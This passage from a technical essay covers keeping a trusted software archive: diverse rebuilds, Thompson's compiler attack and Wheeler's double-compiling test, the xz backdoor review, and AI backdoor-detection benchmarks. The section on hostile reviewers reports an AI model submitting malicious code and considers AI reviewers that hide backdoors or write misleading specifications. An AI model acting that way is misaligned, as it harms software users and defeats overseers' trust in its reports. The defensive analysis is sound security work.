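| Distribution | A bad library or update reaches every machine | Run the build machines on unrelated systems, and build the tools locally |
| Processor maker | A hidden circuit changes the result of a calculation | Use chips from different makers and years, or imitate another processor in software |
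| Cloud provider | An intruder or employee changes the machines' memory or disks | Use several providers, and at least one machine that the keepers own |
| Source | Everyone compiles the same malicious code | Get copies from separate places and compare them, then read the code |

Builders can't vary the source, because different source would give different hashes. Their agreement is therefore no evidence against a backdoor in the source, like the one in xz 5.6.0.

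Distributions are easier to vary, at least partly. After the xz backdoor, Cascadian's rebuilding machine may have run the same bad library as Debian's build machines. A machine that ran an unrelated operating system, and used Debian's tools only inside an isolated build, would have shared less with them. But it would still have downloaded those tools from Debian's snapshot archive, so an attacker who had altered them there could have affected both builds.

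Processor attacks are hard to rule out. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* mentions A2, a sabotaged processor that researchers demonstrated in 2016. A single employee at a chip factory could have planted its hidden circuit. Such a circuit would have to recognise a particular build and alter it usefully, which seems much harder than attacking the software. Even so, an old machine with a different type of processor is cheap protection.

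On a limited budget, three builders with different owners, hardware and operating systems are better than ten rented machines in one data centre. The compiler is harder to vary, because the builders need the same version of the same compiler to produce identical binaries, and most of them will have downloaded the same copy.

### Thompson's attack

In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson explained how to build the kind of compiler backdoor that the Air Force review of Multics had described ten years earlier. The attacker first changes the compiler's source so that the compiler recognises the login program and adds a secret password when compiling it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see this change, so the attacker adds a second one that makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes when compiling it.

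The attacker then compiles this source once, installs the result and restores the original source. The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but the installed compiler adds the backdoor whenever it compiles either one. If ten builders use that compiler, they will all produce the same backdoored login program, and their hashes will match.

Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, and also altered the tool that programmers there would have used to inspect machine code. As far as anyone knows, the group never recognised it as an attack. According to Wheeler, Thompson wrote in 2021 that a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time the group recompiled it. The group noticed the extra bytes and experimented until the self-copying stopped working. A more careful attacker would have tested for this bug. Thompson's code is now public, with notes.

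Criminals have attacked compilers too. Wheeler's dissertation describes Induc, a virus from 2009 that altered copies of the Delphi compiler so that they infected every program they compiled. In 2015 attackers persuaded app developers to use a fake copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, and the security firm FireEye estimated that it had added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps. These attacks spread widely enough for people to notice them. An attack that affected only the login program and the compiler would be much harder to notice.

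### Diverse double-compiling

In 1998, Henry Spencer suggested a way to detect Thompson's attack, and Wheeler developed it into a tested method. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler 2010), first presented in 2005, describes how to use a second compiler to check the first.

Let *A* be the archived compiler's binary, *s* its source, and *T* an unrelated compiler that can compile *s*. In the simplest case, the developers built the compiler with itself.

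1. Compile *s* with *A*. The result should be identical to *A*. If it isn't, the keepers have the wrong settings or an unpredictable compiler, and need to sort that out first.
2. Compile *s* with *T*, and call the result *B*. The machine code in *B* will look different from *A*, because *T* translates programs in its own way. But *B* should behave as *s* describes.
3. Compile *s* with *B*, and call the result *C*.
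4. Compare *C* with *A*, bit for bit.

If *A* is honest, *A* and *B* are two translations of the same source, so they behave in the same way. Given the same input, they should produce the same output, and *C* should be identical to *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's attack, *C* will differ, because *A* played no part in making it. In a shortened form of Wheeler's notation, where *c*(*s*, *X*) means the result of compiling *s* with *X*, the test is whether

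*A* = *c*(*s*, *c*(*s*, *T*))

The first step alone would not detect the attack, since a malicious compiler can reproduce itself perfectly.

The dissertation extends the method to compilers that were built by a different compiler. *T* first compiles the source of this parent compiler, and the result then compiles *s*. Wheeler formally proved that the method works if its assumptions are true. In the experiments, the method passed three clean compilers, including gcc, and detected Thompson's attack in a small Lisp compiler.

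*T* may be slow and may even contain backdoors, as long as none of them affects this test. If the keepers replaced *A* with *T*, they would depend entirely on *T*, but to fool the test an attacker must have corrupted both compilers in a coordinated way. Wheeler adds that the defender can choose *T* after the attack, so the attacker can't be sure which compilers to corrupt.

The method also assumes that the machine doing the comparison is trustworthy, that the keepers have the right source, and that *A* always gives the same output for the same input. If *C* differs from *A*, the cause may be an innocent mistake in one of these. If the two match, the keepers know only that *A* has nothing hidden beyond what is in *s*, so someone still has to read *s* to check for backdoors there.

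A match also covers only the version tested. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which someone adds self-copying code to the source of one release and removes it from the next. The later compiler's source looks clean, but its binary still carries the attack because the earlier compiler built it. The keepers therefore need to test the exact binary they plan to seal.

If *T* is much older than *A* and shares no code with it, *T* is very unlikely to contain anything aimed at *A*, which did not exist yet. A newer *T* is weaker evidence, since its makers could have targeted any compiler that already existed. It is therefore worth sealing several unrelated old compilers, even if nobody would use them for everyday work. The keepers must be able to prove how old the compilers are, and Wheeler recommends protected copies on original media.

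An old *T* may not be able to compile newer source. Even in Wheeler's first experiment, gcc failed to compile a small compiler called tcc until Wheeler removed some annotations from tcc's code. If *T* is too old for such edits to be enough, the keepers can use it to build another compiler that can compile *s*, but they then have to trust that compiler's source as well.

### Starting from 357 bytes

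The keepers can also build a new compiler without using any existing one. Building a compiler normally requires an earlier compiler, and a typical starting set of ready-made tools is about 250 megabytes, far too much machine code to read. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how developers replaced the start of the chain of compilers with a 357-byte program in 2023. Guix could then build more than 22,000 packages from it.

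The tiny program, hex0, comes from a project called stage0. It reads a text file of hexadecimal digits and writes the bytes they stand for. Its own source is a text file listing its 357 bytes in hexadecimal, with comments. Converting those digits to bytes gives exactly the program, so GNU Guix treats the program as source. At two digits per byte, the program is 714 digits long and fits on a sheet of paper. Someone with a processor manual could check every instruction.

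Hex0 builds hex1, a slightly more capable program, followed by the small tools M0, hex2 and M1. These lead to M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C. M2-Planet builds GNU Mes, which contains a fuller C compiler, and ordinary C compilers come next. Each program has readable source and can be built using only the earlier ones.

If nobody has tampered with any of the steps, the final compiler cannot have inherited Thompson's attack from an older binary. But the process depends on more than the 357-byte starting binary. Guix runs the build on an existing Linux kernel and controls it with a prebuilt copy of the programming language Guile. An attacker who had corrupted the kernel, Guile or the processor could interfere with the build. The small binary removes the need for an unreadable compiler binary, but people still have to read the source of every later program in the chain, including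 the full-sized compiler at the end.

Wheeler's method can help check this process. Wheeler's web page describes how developers compiled GNU Mes on Guix, Nix and Debian, with three major versions of gcc, and got identical results every time. They later got the same result with tcc, a different compiler. Wheeler welcomed this as a real use of the method, but warned that the three systems had much in common, including the Linux kernel and a standard library. An attack that had been in gcc since before those three versions diverged could have affected all three builds, so the result with tcc is the most valuable.

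The keepers could also use pnut, Laurent Huberdeau's C compiler. Reproducible Builds reported that pnut can build itself and tcc from readable source using any standard Unix shell, the program that runs typed commands. Unrelated groups have written many shells over several decades, so the keepers could run pnut on shells from different makers and compare the results. This would also work with an old machine whose disk nobody has touched for years.

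The two methods work well together. The keepers can build a compiler from hex0 or a shell, then use it as *T* to test the archived compiler. If the test succeeds, they can keep the archived compiler, which has a long record of use. If it fails and they can't find an innocent reason, they can rebuild the archive with the new compiler. They need to store the source for every step in advance, because the websites that provide it may later be unavailable or untrustworthy.

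### When to collect the results

Packages can stop being reproducible over time, as the F-Droid tests showed. In May 2026, kpcyrd discussed this with cen (2026) in *Grep not actually reproducible on Arch*. If two trusted rebuilders reproduced a package right after its release, their results remain valid even if later attempts fail, unless the two conspired. A later failure matters only to someone who wants to prove the match again, for example to an auditor.

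The keepers of an archive may be in that auditor's position years later, so they need to save the results when they make the copy. A useful record has the package's hash, each builder's signed statement and public key, and a description of the machine and tools. Without the description, nobody can tell whether three builders were independent or used the same cloud account. The record also needs a timestamp, in case someone later steals the builders' keys.

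Bitcoin Core already does part of this. In a discussion of Bitcoin Core's *guix* (2024), a developer mentioned that the project creates an OpenTimestamps proof for the final list of hashes when it publishes a release. The proof shows that the list existed by then, but it doesn't show when each builder signed. The keepers could timestamp the signatures as well.

Results gathered after a deep compromise are weaker, because the attacker may have taken over the builders too. Suppose the keepers sealed a binary in 2025 and an attacker took over all the builders in 2027. If the sealed binary is clean, the attacker can't make a backdoored version match its hash, but can make the builders report a different hash, leading the keepers to throw away a good copy. If the attacker had already backdoored the binary before it was sealed in 2025, the builders could falsely confirm it. Results from 2025 would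 avoid both problems if the attacker had not yet taken over the builders.

After such an attack, the keepers might raise the chance of a shared cause in the earlier arithmetic from 0.01 to 0.2. The chance that the attacker controlled all three matching builds would then be 0.2001, and asking ten more builders with the same weakness would barely lower it.

For older snapshots, these records often don't exist. Bitcoin Core has published signatures from several builders in this form only since version 22.0, and reproduce.debian.net doesn't cover Debian releases before trixie. Anyone who plans to rely on bookworm or an earlier release could organise the rebuilds now and seal the results with the archive. Otherwise, after an attack, the keepers would have to rebuild on whatever machines the attacker was least likely to have reached, such as old computers kept in storage, using tools from discs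 sealed before the attack.

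## Searching archived source code for hidden backdoors

Rebuilding can't expose a backdoor that is already in the source code, like the one in xz 5.6.0, so someone has to search the code for it. Archive keepers can do this long after they seal the files, and can search again whenever better tools appear, because the files don't change.

### Collin's review of the xz commits

After the attack, Lasse Collin reviewed Jia Tan's work on xz and published notes on Tukaani, the project's website. The notes cover each month from December 2022, when Jia Tan was gaining direct access to the repository, to March 2024. Collin left out trivial commits such as typo fixes, checked translations separately and never reviewed the .github directory, which mostly holds settings for automated tests.

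Collin reduced the reading by confirming that the changes copied into the older release series were sound. After that, only the main line of development needed a full review. Each commit or group of commits got a short verdict, usually just "OK". The notes have no formal scale, but the verdicts fall roughly into these classes:

| Verdict | Example |
|---|---|
| Fine as written | Most of the commits |
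| Fine after later corrections | A test with a memory leak, which Collin fixed a few days later |
| Harmless but unwanted | Additions to the library's interface that Collin thought useless and accepted because Jia Tan kept insisting |
| No longer relevant | Support for IFUNC, which Collin has since removed |
| Part of the backdoor | The disguised test files, and preparations that began in January 2024 |
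| Other sabotage | The check for Landlock |

Apart from the known payload, the only malicious change Collin found was the Landlock sabotage, a single full stop at the start of a line in the build file that checks for this protective feature.

One commit from February 2024 looks like the kind of deliberate memory error that Debian's developers had worried about. To speed up decompression, it checks only once per loop that 21 bytes of input remain, although each loop can reach the byte-reading step up to 48 times. Collin explains that this step reads a byte only when it needs one, which can't happen every time, and he confirmed the 21-byte limit both mathematically and by experiment. An outsider would have needed a long time to establish that the commit was harmless.

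Other large commits were easier to check. When a commit was described as only reordering lines, Collin gave a command that cancels out matching removed and added lines, so any other change stands out.

Collin also checked the tarballs that Jia Tan had built (5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6) against the repository and found nothing malicious. The tarballs for 5.4.5, the version Debian went back to, had the wrong file owners and permissions. Collin had noticed this before the release and suspected that Jia Tan had used the wrong packaging command, but Jia Tan would not admit it. The tarballs' contents matched a copy that Collin had made independently.

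The notes also correct the usual account of 5.4.2, the version Gentoo chose. Jia Tan signed its tag in the repository, but Collin created and signed the tarball. The signature is therefore better evidence for trusting the tarball than it seemed, and the only reason to return to 5.4.1 instead is the commits made between the two versions.

Jia Tan had deceived Collin for two years, so a second reviewer would have been welcome. But Collin knew things that no outsider could. People had flagged one commit as a possible forgery because of its time zone, and Collin recalled agreeing that Jia Tan would make it in Collin's name. Few archived packages will have a reviewer with such knowledge, and even with Collin reviewing, the cleaned releases took two months.

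### Comparing the tarball with the repository

The script that triggered the xz backdoor was in the tarball but not in the repository. Even so, Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen concluded that a careful packager would not have caught the backdoor by comparing the two. He describes his test in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, published on Optimized by Otto.

Kekäläinen downloaded Debian's xz source packages, checked their signatures and compared the newest tarball's hash with that of the file on the project's site. Kekäläinen then compared Debian's packaging files with Debian's repository, and the tarball with the project's repository. For 5.8.1, a clean version from 2025, the packaging files differed only in the time of one changelog entry, by about five minutes. The tarball contained more than 70,000 lines that the project's repository lacked. Nearly all of these extra lines are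 normal, because xz uses Autotools, a set of programs that generate build scripts when a developer prepares a release.

Jia Tan hid the trigger in one of these files, build-to-host.m4. The file was new in 5.6.0, but Autotools often adds new files, and 5.8.1 includes a genuine one with the same name. The file's language is also hard to read, and legitimate files of this type are full of commands that run other commands. Kekäläinen found one small clue: the file's header gave its version number as 30, while copies in other Debian packages had numbers such as 3 or 5a. Kekäläinen thought that checking for such mismatches would take an "insane" amount of extra work, and that it would be simpler for projects to stop using Autotools.

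That judgement is fair for a volunteer who imports new releases by hand, but may be too pessimistic for an archive. A program can regenerate the extra files from the repository, or compare their hashes with a list of genuine copies from the projects that publish them. The altered build-to-host.m4 would have matched none of the genuine copies. Some legitimate files would also fail to match, because developers edit them or use unusual versions. It's unclear how many files the keepers would have to read, but they would only have to do this once for each sealed version.

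The test had other limits. Kekäläinen knew where the backdoor was, looked at one package, and assumed that Debian's build machines were uncompromised. Many packages would also be harder to check than xz. About 7% of Debian's source packages, including the basic tools Coreutils and Bash, don't have their packaging on Debian's Git server. Kekäläinen has also seen tarballs that Debian's maintainers made by hand, which match nothing the original project published, though none appeared malicious.

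### An order for the search

Nobody can read a whole distribution closely, so it makes sense to start with checks that take little effort and are based on known backdoors.

1. List the files that are in each tarball but not in the repository. A program can do this for the whole archive, then regenerate or match most of the files. People read the rest.
2. Look for binary test files that nobody has explained. Kekäläinen thought another xz developer might have noticed that Jia Tan added test data but no test code. This is a weak clue, because xz's test script automatically tries any file whose name fits a pattern. It is better to ask whether a readable program can recreate the file. If not, the keepers can delete it before building and run the tests on a separate copy. With its test files gone, xz 5.6.0 would have had no payload to unpack.
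3. Read the build scripts, and check that the finished program has the protections its documentation promises. This would have revealed the missing Landlock support without anyone having to spot the full stop.
4. Review the work of contributors who later turned out to be malicious, in every project they touched, including any commits they could have made under other people's names.
5. Read the code that handles a stranger's data before login, including every library it loads. The fixed password in Juniper's ScreenOS was in code of this kind. Cryptographic constants also belong here, because someone can recompute them if the designers published how they chose them.

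The last item takes by far the most reading. For a server on the internet, it may still be best to read it first, since a backdoor there is most valuable to an attacker.

### How well AI systems find backdoors

AI systems are already good at finding ordinary vulnerabilities, but they may not be as good at finding backdoors, which somebody has tried to disguise as normal code.

In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) describe a public test of how well AI agents find backdoors. They planted backdoors in open source network programs, compiled the programs, and gave the agents the binaries and standard analysis tools, but no source code. To pass, an agent usually had to name the exact location of the backdoor. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 49% of tasks. Across all models, 28% of attempts on clean programs ended in a false alarm.

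Detection and false-alarm rates vary a lot between models. In a later ranking, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors with false alarms on 17% of the clean programs, and a version of GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% with no false alarms. A low false-alarm rate alone doesn't show that a model is good at finding backdoors. According to Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative2*, GPT-5 was right every time on a clean copy of a program called Sozu, but it found only 2% of the planted backdoors.

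In one worrying failure, Claude Opus 4.6 missed a backdoor that the researchers had added to dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses. The backdoor was seven lines of code that made dnsmasq run any command sent to it in a certain kind of packet. Claude found the right function and saw that it ran commands, but decided that this was probably dnsmasq's normal script feature without checking where the commands came from. If a model accepts the first innocent explanation it finds, an attacker can hide a backdoor by making it look like a normal feature.

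These figures probably understate what current models can do with an archive, because the tests covered models only up to early 2026 and source code is easier to read than machine code. But the researchers say a skilled person could have spotted their backdoors fairly easily. There seem to be no published detection rates for backdoors hidden in source code as carefully as Jia Tan's.

The closest recent evidence concerns accidental bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about code that breaks an unstated rule for how the program should behave. Such bugs often cause no crash, so they resemble backdoors more than memory errors do, but nobody has tried to hide them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports results on 21 known bugs. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 by reviewing the source, and 20 when the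 researchers told it which rule the code was supposed to follow. The newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 without being told the rule.

The keepers could copy two features of that experiment. They can give the reviewer written rules to check the code against, such as "nobody can log in without a valid password or key", instead of asking it to look for anything suspicious. They can also ask for an input that triggers the suspected behaviour, which filters out false findings.

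False alarms matter a great deal in a large archive. If one package in an archive of 5,000 has a backdoor, a reviewer with Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rates would flag about 850 clean packages and have a 51% chance of missing the bad one. Grabowski and colleagues want a false-alarm rate below 0.001% for practical malware detection. People preparing an archive over several months could tolerate a much higher rate, since 1% would leave them about 50 clean packages to examine by hand.

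Even an unreliable review can be useful. In the earlier model with a mean latency of three years, finding 49% of a snapshot's latent backdoors reduces *B*(*d*) about as much as two more years of age. With the heavier-tailed curve, the same review of a three-year-old snapshot has the same effect as nearly six more years of age, because age removes the longest-lived backdoors so slowly. A review also doesn't require giving up any security fixes. Both figures are optimistic, since a backdoor that people have missed for years is probably also harder than average for an AI model to find.

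### Machine-checked proofs

Unlike a review, which can miss things, a proof covers every case within its stated scope. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open source libraries.

The researchers started from tests that Google's oss-fuzz service already had for these libraries, which feed the code odd inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they turned each test into a precise statement that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). Claude then wrote proofs of these statements, and a program called Rocq checked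 them. The proofs cover 239 test programs and assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor with a simplified model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory.

A backdoor that never crashes can pass these proofs, because they don't cover whether the program gives the right answer, accepts a secret password or leaks a key. A similar proof would not have exposed Juniper's altered constant. The proofs do rule out memory errors within the tested code, including deliberate ones like the one Debian's developers feared in xz.

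Keepers can't simply apply these proofs to an old archive. Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs along the way, including a buffer overflow in the library libexpat, according to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). In those cases the proof applies to the repaired code, not the archived version. Also, most archives hold programs for x86 processors rather than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what may be the first published proof covering the whole run of an ordinary x86 Linux program.

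Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that nobody has to trust the compiler, because these proofs are about the binary. They are therefore useful against a compiler backdoor, within the limits of the proved property. But people still have to trust the model of the processor and operating system. Keles also wants researchers to name the properties they proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

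Earlier in 2026, a tester used Claude to run a version of the compression library zlib 105 million times. AI agents had written this version in the language Lean and proved it correct. The tests found no memory errors in the application code but two bugs in parts the proofs didn't cover, as quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). One, according to kirancodes.me, was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs.

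Proofs could exclude more backdoors if they covered more of a program's behaviour. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for its format. A decompressor proven to give the right output for every input can't give a special output for an attacker's secret file. Compression formats and ciphers have standards precise enough for such a proof, but a complete login program usually doesn't have one.

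### When the reviewer may be hostile

After an attack by an AI system, the keepers may have good reason to distrust an AI reviewer. Mythos 5, which found 11 of the logic bugs, also tried to submit malicious code to an open source project, as Deutscher reported in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (2026). A hostile reviewer could propose a "repair" that contains a backdoor, or conceal a backdoor it has found. The keepers can prevent malicious repairs by running the reviewer offline, giving it a read-only copy and accepting only a list of places to check, but it is harder to deal with a reviewer concealing what it finds.

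Using several unrelated reviewers can catch one reviewer's mistakes. On the clean copy of Sozu, 11 of the 14 models were right every time, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2.5 were wrong every time, so checking either against most of the others would have exposed the error. For finding backdoors, the gain depends on whether the reviewers miss the same ones. Two reviewers that find 49% and 46% would together find 72% if their misses were independent, but only 49% if the weaker one found nothing new. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public code, so the true figure is probably in between. A human reviewer, or an open-weight model sealed before the suspected attack, would add more variety than another current model.

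The keepers can also plant backdoors in copies of some packages, mix these with unmodified packages, and count how many of the backdoors the reviewer reports. If it finds all of 30 planted backdoors, its miss rate for backdoors of that kind is probably below 10%. The planted backdoors need to be new, because any recent model has probably learned about the xz backdoor from its training data. This test measures skill better than honesty, because a hostile reviewer that could tell the planted backdoors from the real ones might report only the planted ones.

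Proofs depend much less on the reviewer's honesty. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if an AI system writes nonsense, because a small, verified proof checker will reject any invalid proof. The keepers could therefore accept a proof from a model they distrust completely, as long as they trust the checker. A bug in the checker might still let an invalid proof through, so they could use two checkers written by different people. According to Lean (2026), disagreement between independent checkers exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

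A person still has to read the statement being proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, stress that a checked proof holds only for its own model and specification, and a hostile AI could write a specification that sounds strict but allows the backdoor. Reading the specification is at least less work than reading the proof, which is about 600,000 lines long for one binary of 18,000 instructions.

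## Assembling the archive from several dates

No single date suits a whole archive, because an offline compiler should be old and a web server should be recent. The archive's keepers can instead seal several complete sets of software from different dates and use each set for the jobs it suits. Debian's archived releases work well for this.

### Three layers

| Layer | Software | Jobs | Network | Start the next layer when |
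|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A minimal Debian 11, as released in August 2021 | Checking hashes and signatures, unpacking source, compiling | None | Two or more base machines agree on every hash, and the compiler has passed Wheeler's test |
| Middle | Debian 12 from June 2023, rebuilt on the base machines, with fixes | File storage, programming and office work | A closed one | The recent layer has fixes for every known flaw that outsiders could reach |
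| Recent | Debian 13 from August 2025, with current fixes and matching rebuilds | Websites, email and remote logins | The internet | A newer release has equally good evidence, or support ends |

The base layer uses the oldest software because a backdoor there could corrupt everything the base machines build. A backdoor in the recent layer can't infect the base as long as files move in only one direction. Discs from the sealed archive go into a base machine, newly written disks come out, and no disk from a networked machine goes in.

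Debian 11 came out two months before Jia Tan's first patch to xz and 15 months before ChatGPT. Under the earlier invented inputs for human attackers, a program in it would now contain 0.10 latent backdoors on average, about half as many as one in Debian 12 or a rebuilt Debian 13. The middle layer is therefore mainly for people who fear coding agents, although even Debian 13 has had limited exposure to them, because Debian began freezing it on 15 March 2025, less than a month after Claude Code's launch. A small organisation could reasonably skip the middle layer.

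An organisation may need a public web page long before its recent layer is ready. It can host the page on a machine that holds nothing valuable and has no connection to its other machines, then wipe that machine later.

The recent layer also needs a maximum age. Chainguard's *What Is a Build Horizon?* describes a rule that requires an organisation to rebuild each program or system image from up-to-date source after a fixed period, so that forgotten copies don't keep running with old flaws. Some tools for reproducible builds stamp every image with 1 January 1970, which makes a new image look half a century old. The keepers can avoid this by stamping images with the date of the last source change instead.

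### Adding fixes to an old base

Debian already maintains old software in the way an archive needs. It stops accepting new versions months before a release, and afterwards it changes packages mainly to repair them. Wichert (2001) explained in *security faq addition* that the less a release changes, the less likely a security fix is to break something unexpectedly. In a talk that LWN covered, a speaker named Henrique described a program that is at version 4 in Debian's stable release and version 3 in the previous release. If the program's developers fix a flaw in version 5, Debian looks for the smallest change that repairs it and adapts that change to versions 4 and 3. Users who look only at the version number may think they still have the flaw, so Wichert told them to read the package's changelog.

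A backport dates from after the cutoff and could carry a new backdoor, but it is usually short enough to read. The keepers can handle each one as follows:

1. Find the original fix and leave out any changes that don't repair the flaw.
2. Ask two people to read the adapted version, at least one of whom didn't write it.
3. Run an input that triggers the flaw, and confirm that it works before the fix and fails afterwards.
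4. Build the repaired program on two machines and compare the hashes.
5. Store the fix as a separate file, with its author, date and hash.

A short change can still do great harm. In 2006 a Debian maintainer disabled a few lines of the encryption library OpenSSL because a memory-checking tool complained about them. This removed nearly all the randomness from keys generated on Debian machines, leaving so few possible keys that an attacker could try them all. Nobody announced the problem until May 2008. This Time Self-Hosted (2008) called it an "EPIC FAIL" and criticised Debian's habit of patching programs heavily. The change was a mistake, but a deliberate backdoor could have looked the same. A fix by the program's own developers is a safer starting point, because they are more likely to know why a strange-looking line is there.

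Some fixes never appear on any list of flaws. Léo (2021) argued on a GNU mailing list that projects often fix security problems without announcing them, and that no distribution can watch every project's history. Léo therefore preferred to ship the latest versions, even when that meant updating many other packages. This is a strong objection to running an old web server with backported fixes, but it matters much less for a compiler that strangers cannot reach.

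### When kernel support ends

The Linux kernel gets too many fixes for anyone to read them all. OpenNET's *Changelog in Linux kernel 5.10.275*, which covers a single update from November 2026, has more than 60 entries before the letter B. The keepers can read less by building a small kernel and checking only the fixes for the parts they include.

The kernel's developers also eventually stop providing fixes. They usually promise two years of support for a long-term version and extend it if enough companies are interested, according to the project's page *Active kernel releases*. Version 5.10, which Debian 11 uses, got six years. OpenNET's *Прекращение поддержки LTS-ядер Linux 5.10 и 5.15* (2026) reports that its last update, 5.10.276, came out on 1 December 2026, together with the last one for 5.15. Both versions still have many unpatched vulnerabilities, according to Krčmář's *Končí podpora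 linuxových jader řady 5.x, mají spoustu nezáplatovaných zranitelností*.

Support for Linux 6.1 and 6.6 is due to end in December 2027, and support for 6.12 and 6.18 in December 2028. These dates can change. The end date for 6.12 was December 2026 until the maintainers extended it this year, according to It's FOSS's *Your Linux LTS Kernel Will Be Supported Longer Than You Thought*.

Some organisations support old kernels for longer. The Civil Infrastructure Platform, a Linux Foundation project for industrial systems, maintains several versions, including 5.10, 6.1 and 6.12, for 10 to 20 years. But it covers only a narrow range of hardware and settings, according to a reply to alspnost (2026) in *LLTS*. For commercial distributions, FOSS Force (2026) lists standard support periods of ten years for Red Hat and up to 16 for SUSE, and a total of 15 years for Ubuntu's paying customers. Buying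 support saves a lot of work, but after a deep compromise the vendor's build machines may be suspect too. The keepers would be wise to save the vendor's fixes as source, in dated batches, while they still trust the vendor.

### Lowering exposure without patches

Disconnecting a machine from every network removes more risk than any other step, so the base layer can use an unsupported kernel. Leaving out components is the next best step. In November 2026, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-99362* gave a severity of 9.8 out of 10 to a flaw in the kernel's NFS server, which shares files over a network. A kernel built without the NFS server doesn't have this flaw, whatever its age. Distributions include the server, along with thousands of other options, because their kernels have to run on almost any machine. An archive for three known computer models can leave out most of these options.

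Other machines have to keep running a service while the fix is prepared. Shirudo, a free tool that OpenAI and Cisco released on 23 November 2026, can block some attacks in the meantime. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) describes how an AI agent reproduces an attack and writes a "shield", a small program that runs inside the kernel or the application and blocks the behaviour the attack depends on. The team checks that normal requests still get through, and an operator approves the shield. Each machine then downloads it, verifies its signature and starts it without a reboot. The shield is retired once the real fix is in place.

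In a test that Shirudo's makers ran under conditions they set, a shield stopped an attack on the search program Elasticsearch, which kept running (Zorz, 2026, *Linux patches can take weeks, and OpenAI and Cisco built Shirudo*). *shirudo* (Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki) reports a broader experiment on 489 severe flaws. AI-written programs could detect attacks on 317 of them, but the team had verified only 30 shields that block an attack, about 6% of the 489. Blocking often had side effects. For instance, one way to stop Copy Fail is to prevent programs from creating a socket, a channel for exchanging data that legitimate programs may also need.

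*Shirudo* (Bisi, 2026) describes the tool as a way to gain time, not a replacement for patching. Bisi had tried it only in a training lab. In an archive, it fits only the recent layer, because production use requires a TPM 2.0 security chip and a kernel with Shirudo's own patches, and adding those patches to a 2021 kernel would bring in far more new code than a typical backport. A shield is also new code that runs with high privileges, so it needs the same review as a backport.

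### Old software on new machines

A kernel from 2021 has no drivers for a network card or graphics chip designed in 2025. Soroka (2026) warns in *Secure Boot Is the Least of Your Problems* that even current Linux can have trouble with a brand-new laptop. The simplest remedy is to store several computers from the base layer's period with the archive, along with spare disks and power supplies, and start the computers once a year.

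Manufacturers stop fixing the firmware (the built-in software that starts the machine) in old computers. When Binarly (2024) reported a flaw in an Intel server system, Intel replied that the product had reached end of life and would get no more updates. Such a machine may still be good enough for compiling offline, but not for use on a network.

A recovery team could run into another firmware flaw while reinstalling its machines. Most manufacturers build their firmware from the open source project EDK II, whose network boot code contains an error from April 2008. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) explains that an attacker who can reach a machine during a network boot can crash it by sending oversized error messages. An attacker who also knows the exact firmware build can run code before the operating system loads. The firmware's Secure Boot feature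 is supposed to accept only signed boot software, but Google's researchers used the flaw to start an unsigned system with the feature switched on.

Reinstalling from discs or USB sticks avoids the flaw, but it is slower than reinstalling many machines at once over a network, which companies often do and a hurried recovery team would be tempted to do. If the team has too many machines for discs or sticks, it can use a network that connects them only to a trusted installation server. The repaired code has existed since October, but Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that it could take months to reach machines in use. Each manufacturer also delivers it as a new binary, which the keepers usually can't rebuild. It is reasonable to leave the old firmware on a base machine that never starts over a network.

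Secure Boot may also reject the archive's own software. Most Linux distributions start through shim, a small boot loader that Microsoft signs. In July 2026 researchers reported that almost a dozen old versions of shim were vulnerable, and a revocation list now blocks them (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts find attackers can exploit decades-old UEFI flaws to gain access*). A computer with the updated list will not start from an archived disc that uses one of these versions, while a computer without it will run the vulnerable loader.

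Microsoft's older signing key, which dates from 2011, expired in June 2026 (OpenNET, 2026). Computers that trust this key generally still accept software signed with it, but a new computer may trust only the 2023 replacement. The keepers can avoid depending on either key by installing their own and using it to sign their boot loader and kernel, as Botmonster Tech's *Replace Microsoft's Secure Boot keys with your own* (2026) explains. It is best to test this on the stored machines before an emergency.

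Ordinary certificates expire as well. In September 2021, one root certificate expired, and many older devices could no longer open websites that used Let's Encrypt, a large free certificate authority. Setting an offline base machine's clock to 2021 avoids most such failures, but a networked machine needs the right time and current certificates. Machines on the closed network can use certificates that the organisation issues itself.

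File formats also limit how old the archived software can be. Ubuntu has compressed its packages with zstd since late 2021, and Debian 11's package installer, dpkg, can't unpack them. A database program usually can't open files written by a much newer version. The keepers can reduce the problem by also storing important data in plain formats, such as text exports of databases, and testing those exports with the old programs.

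### Dates for five components

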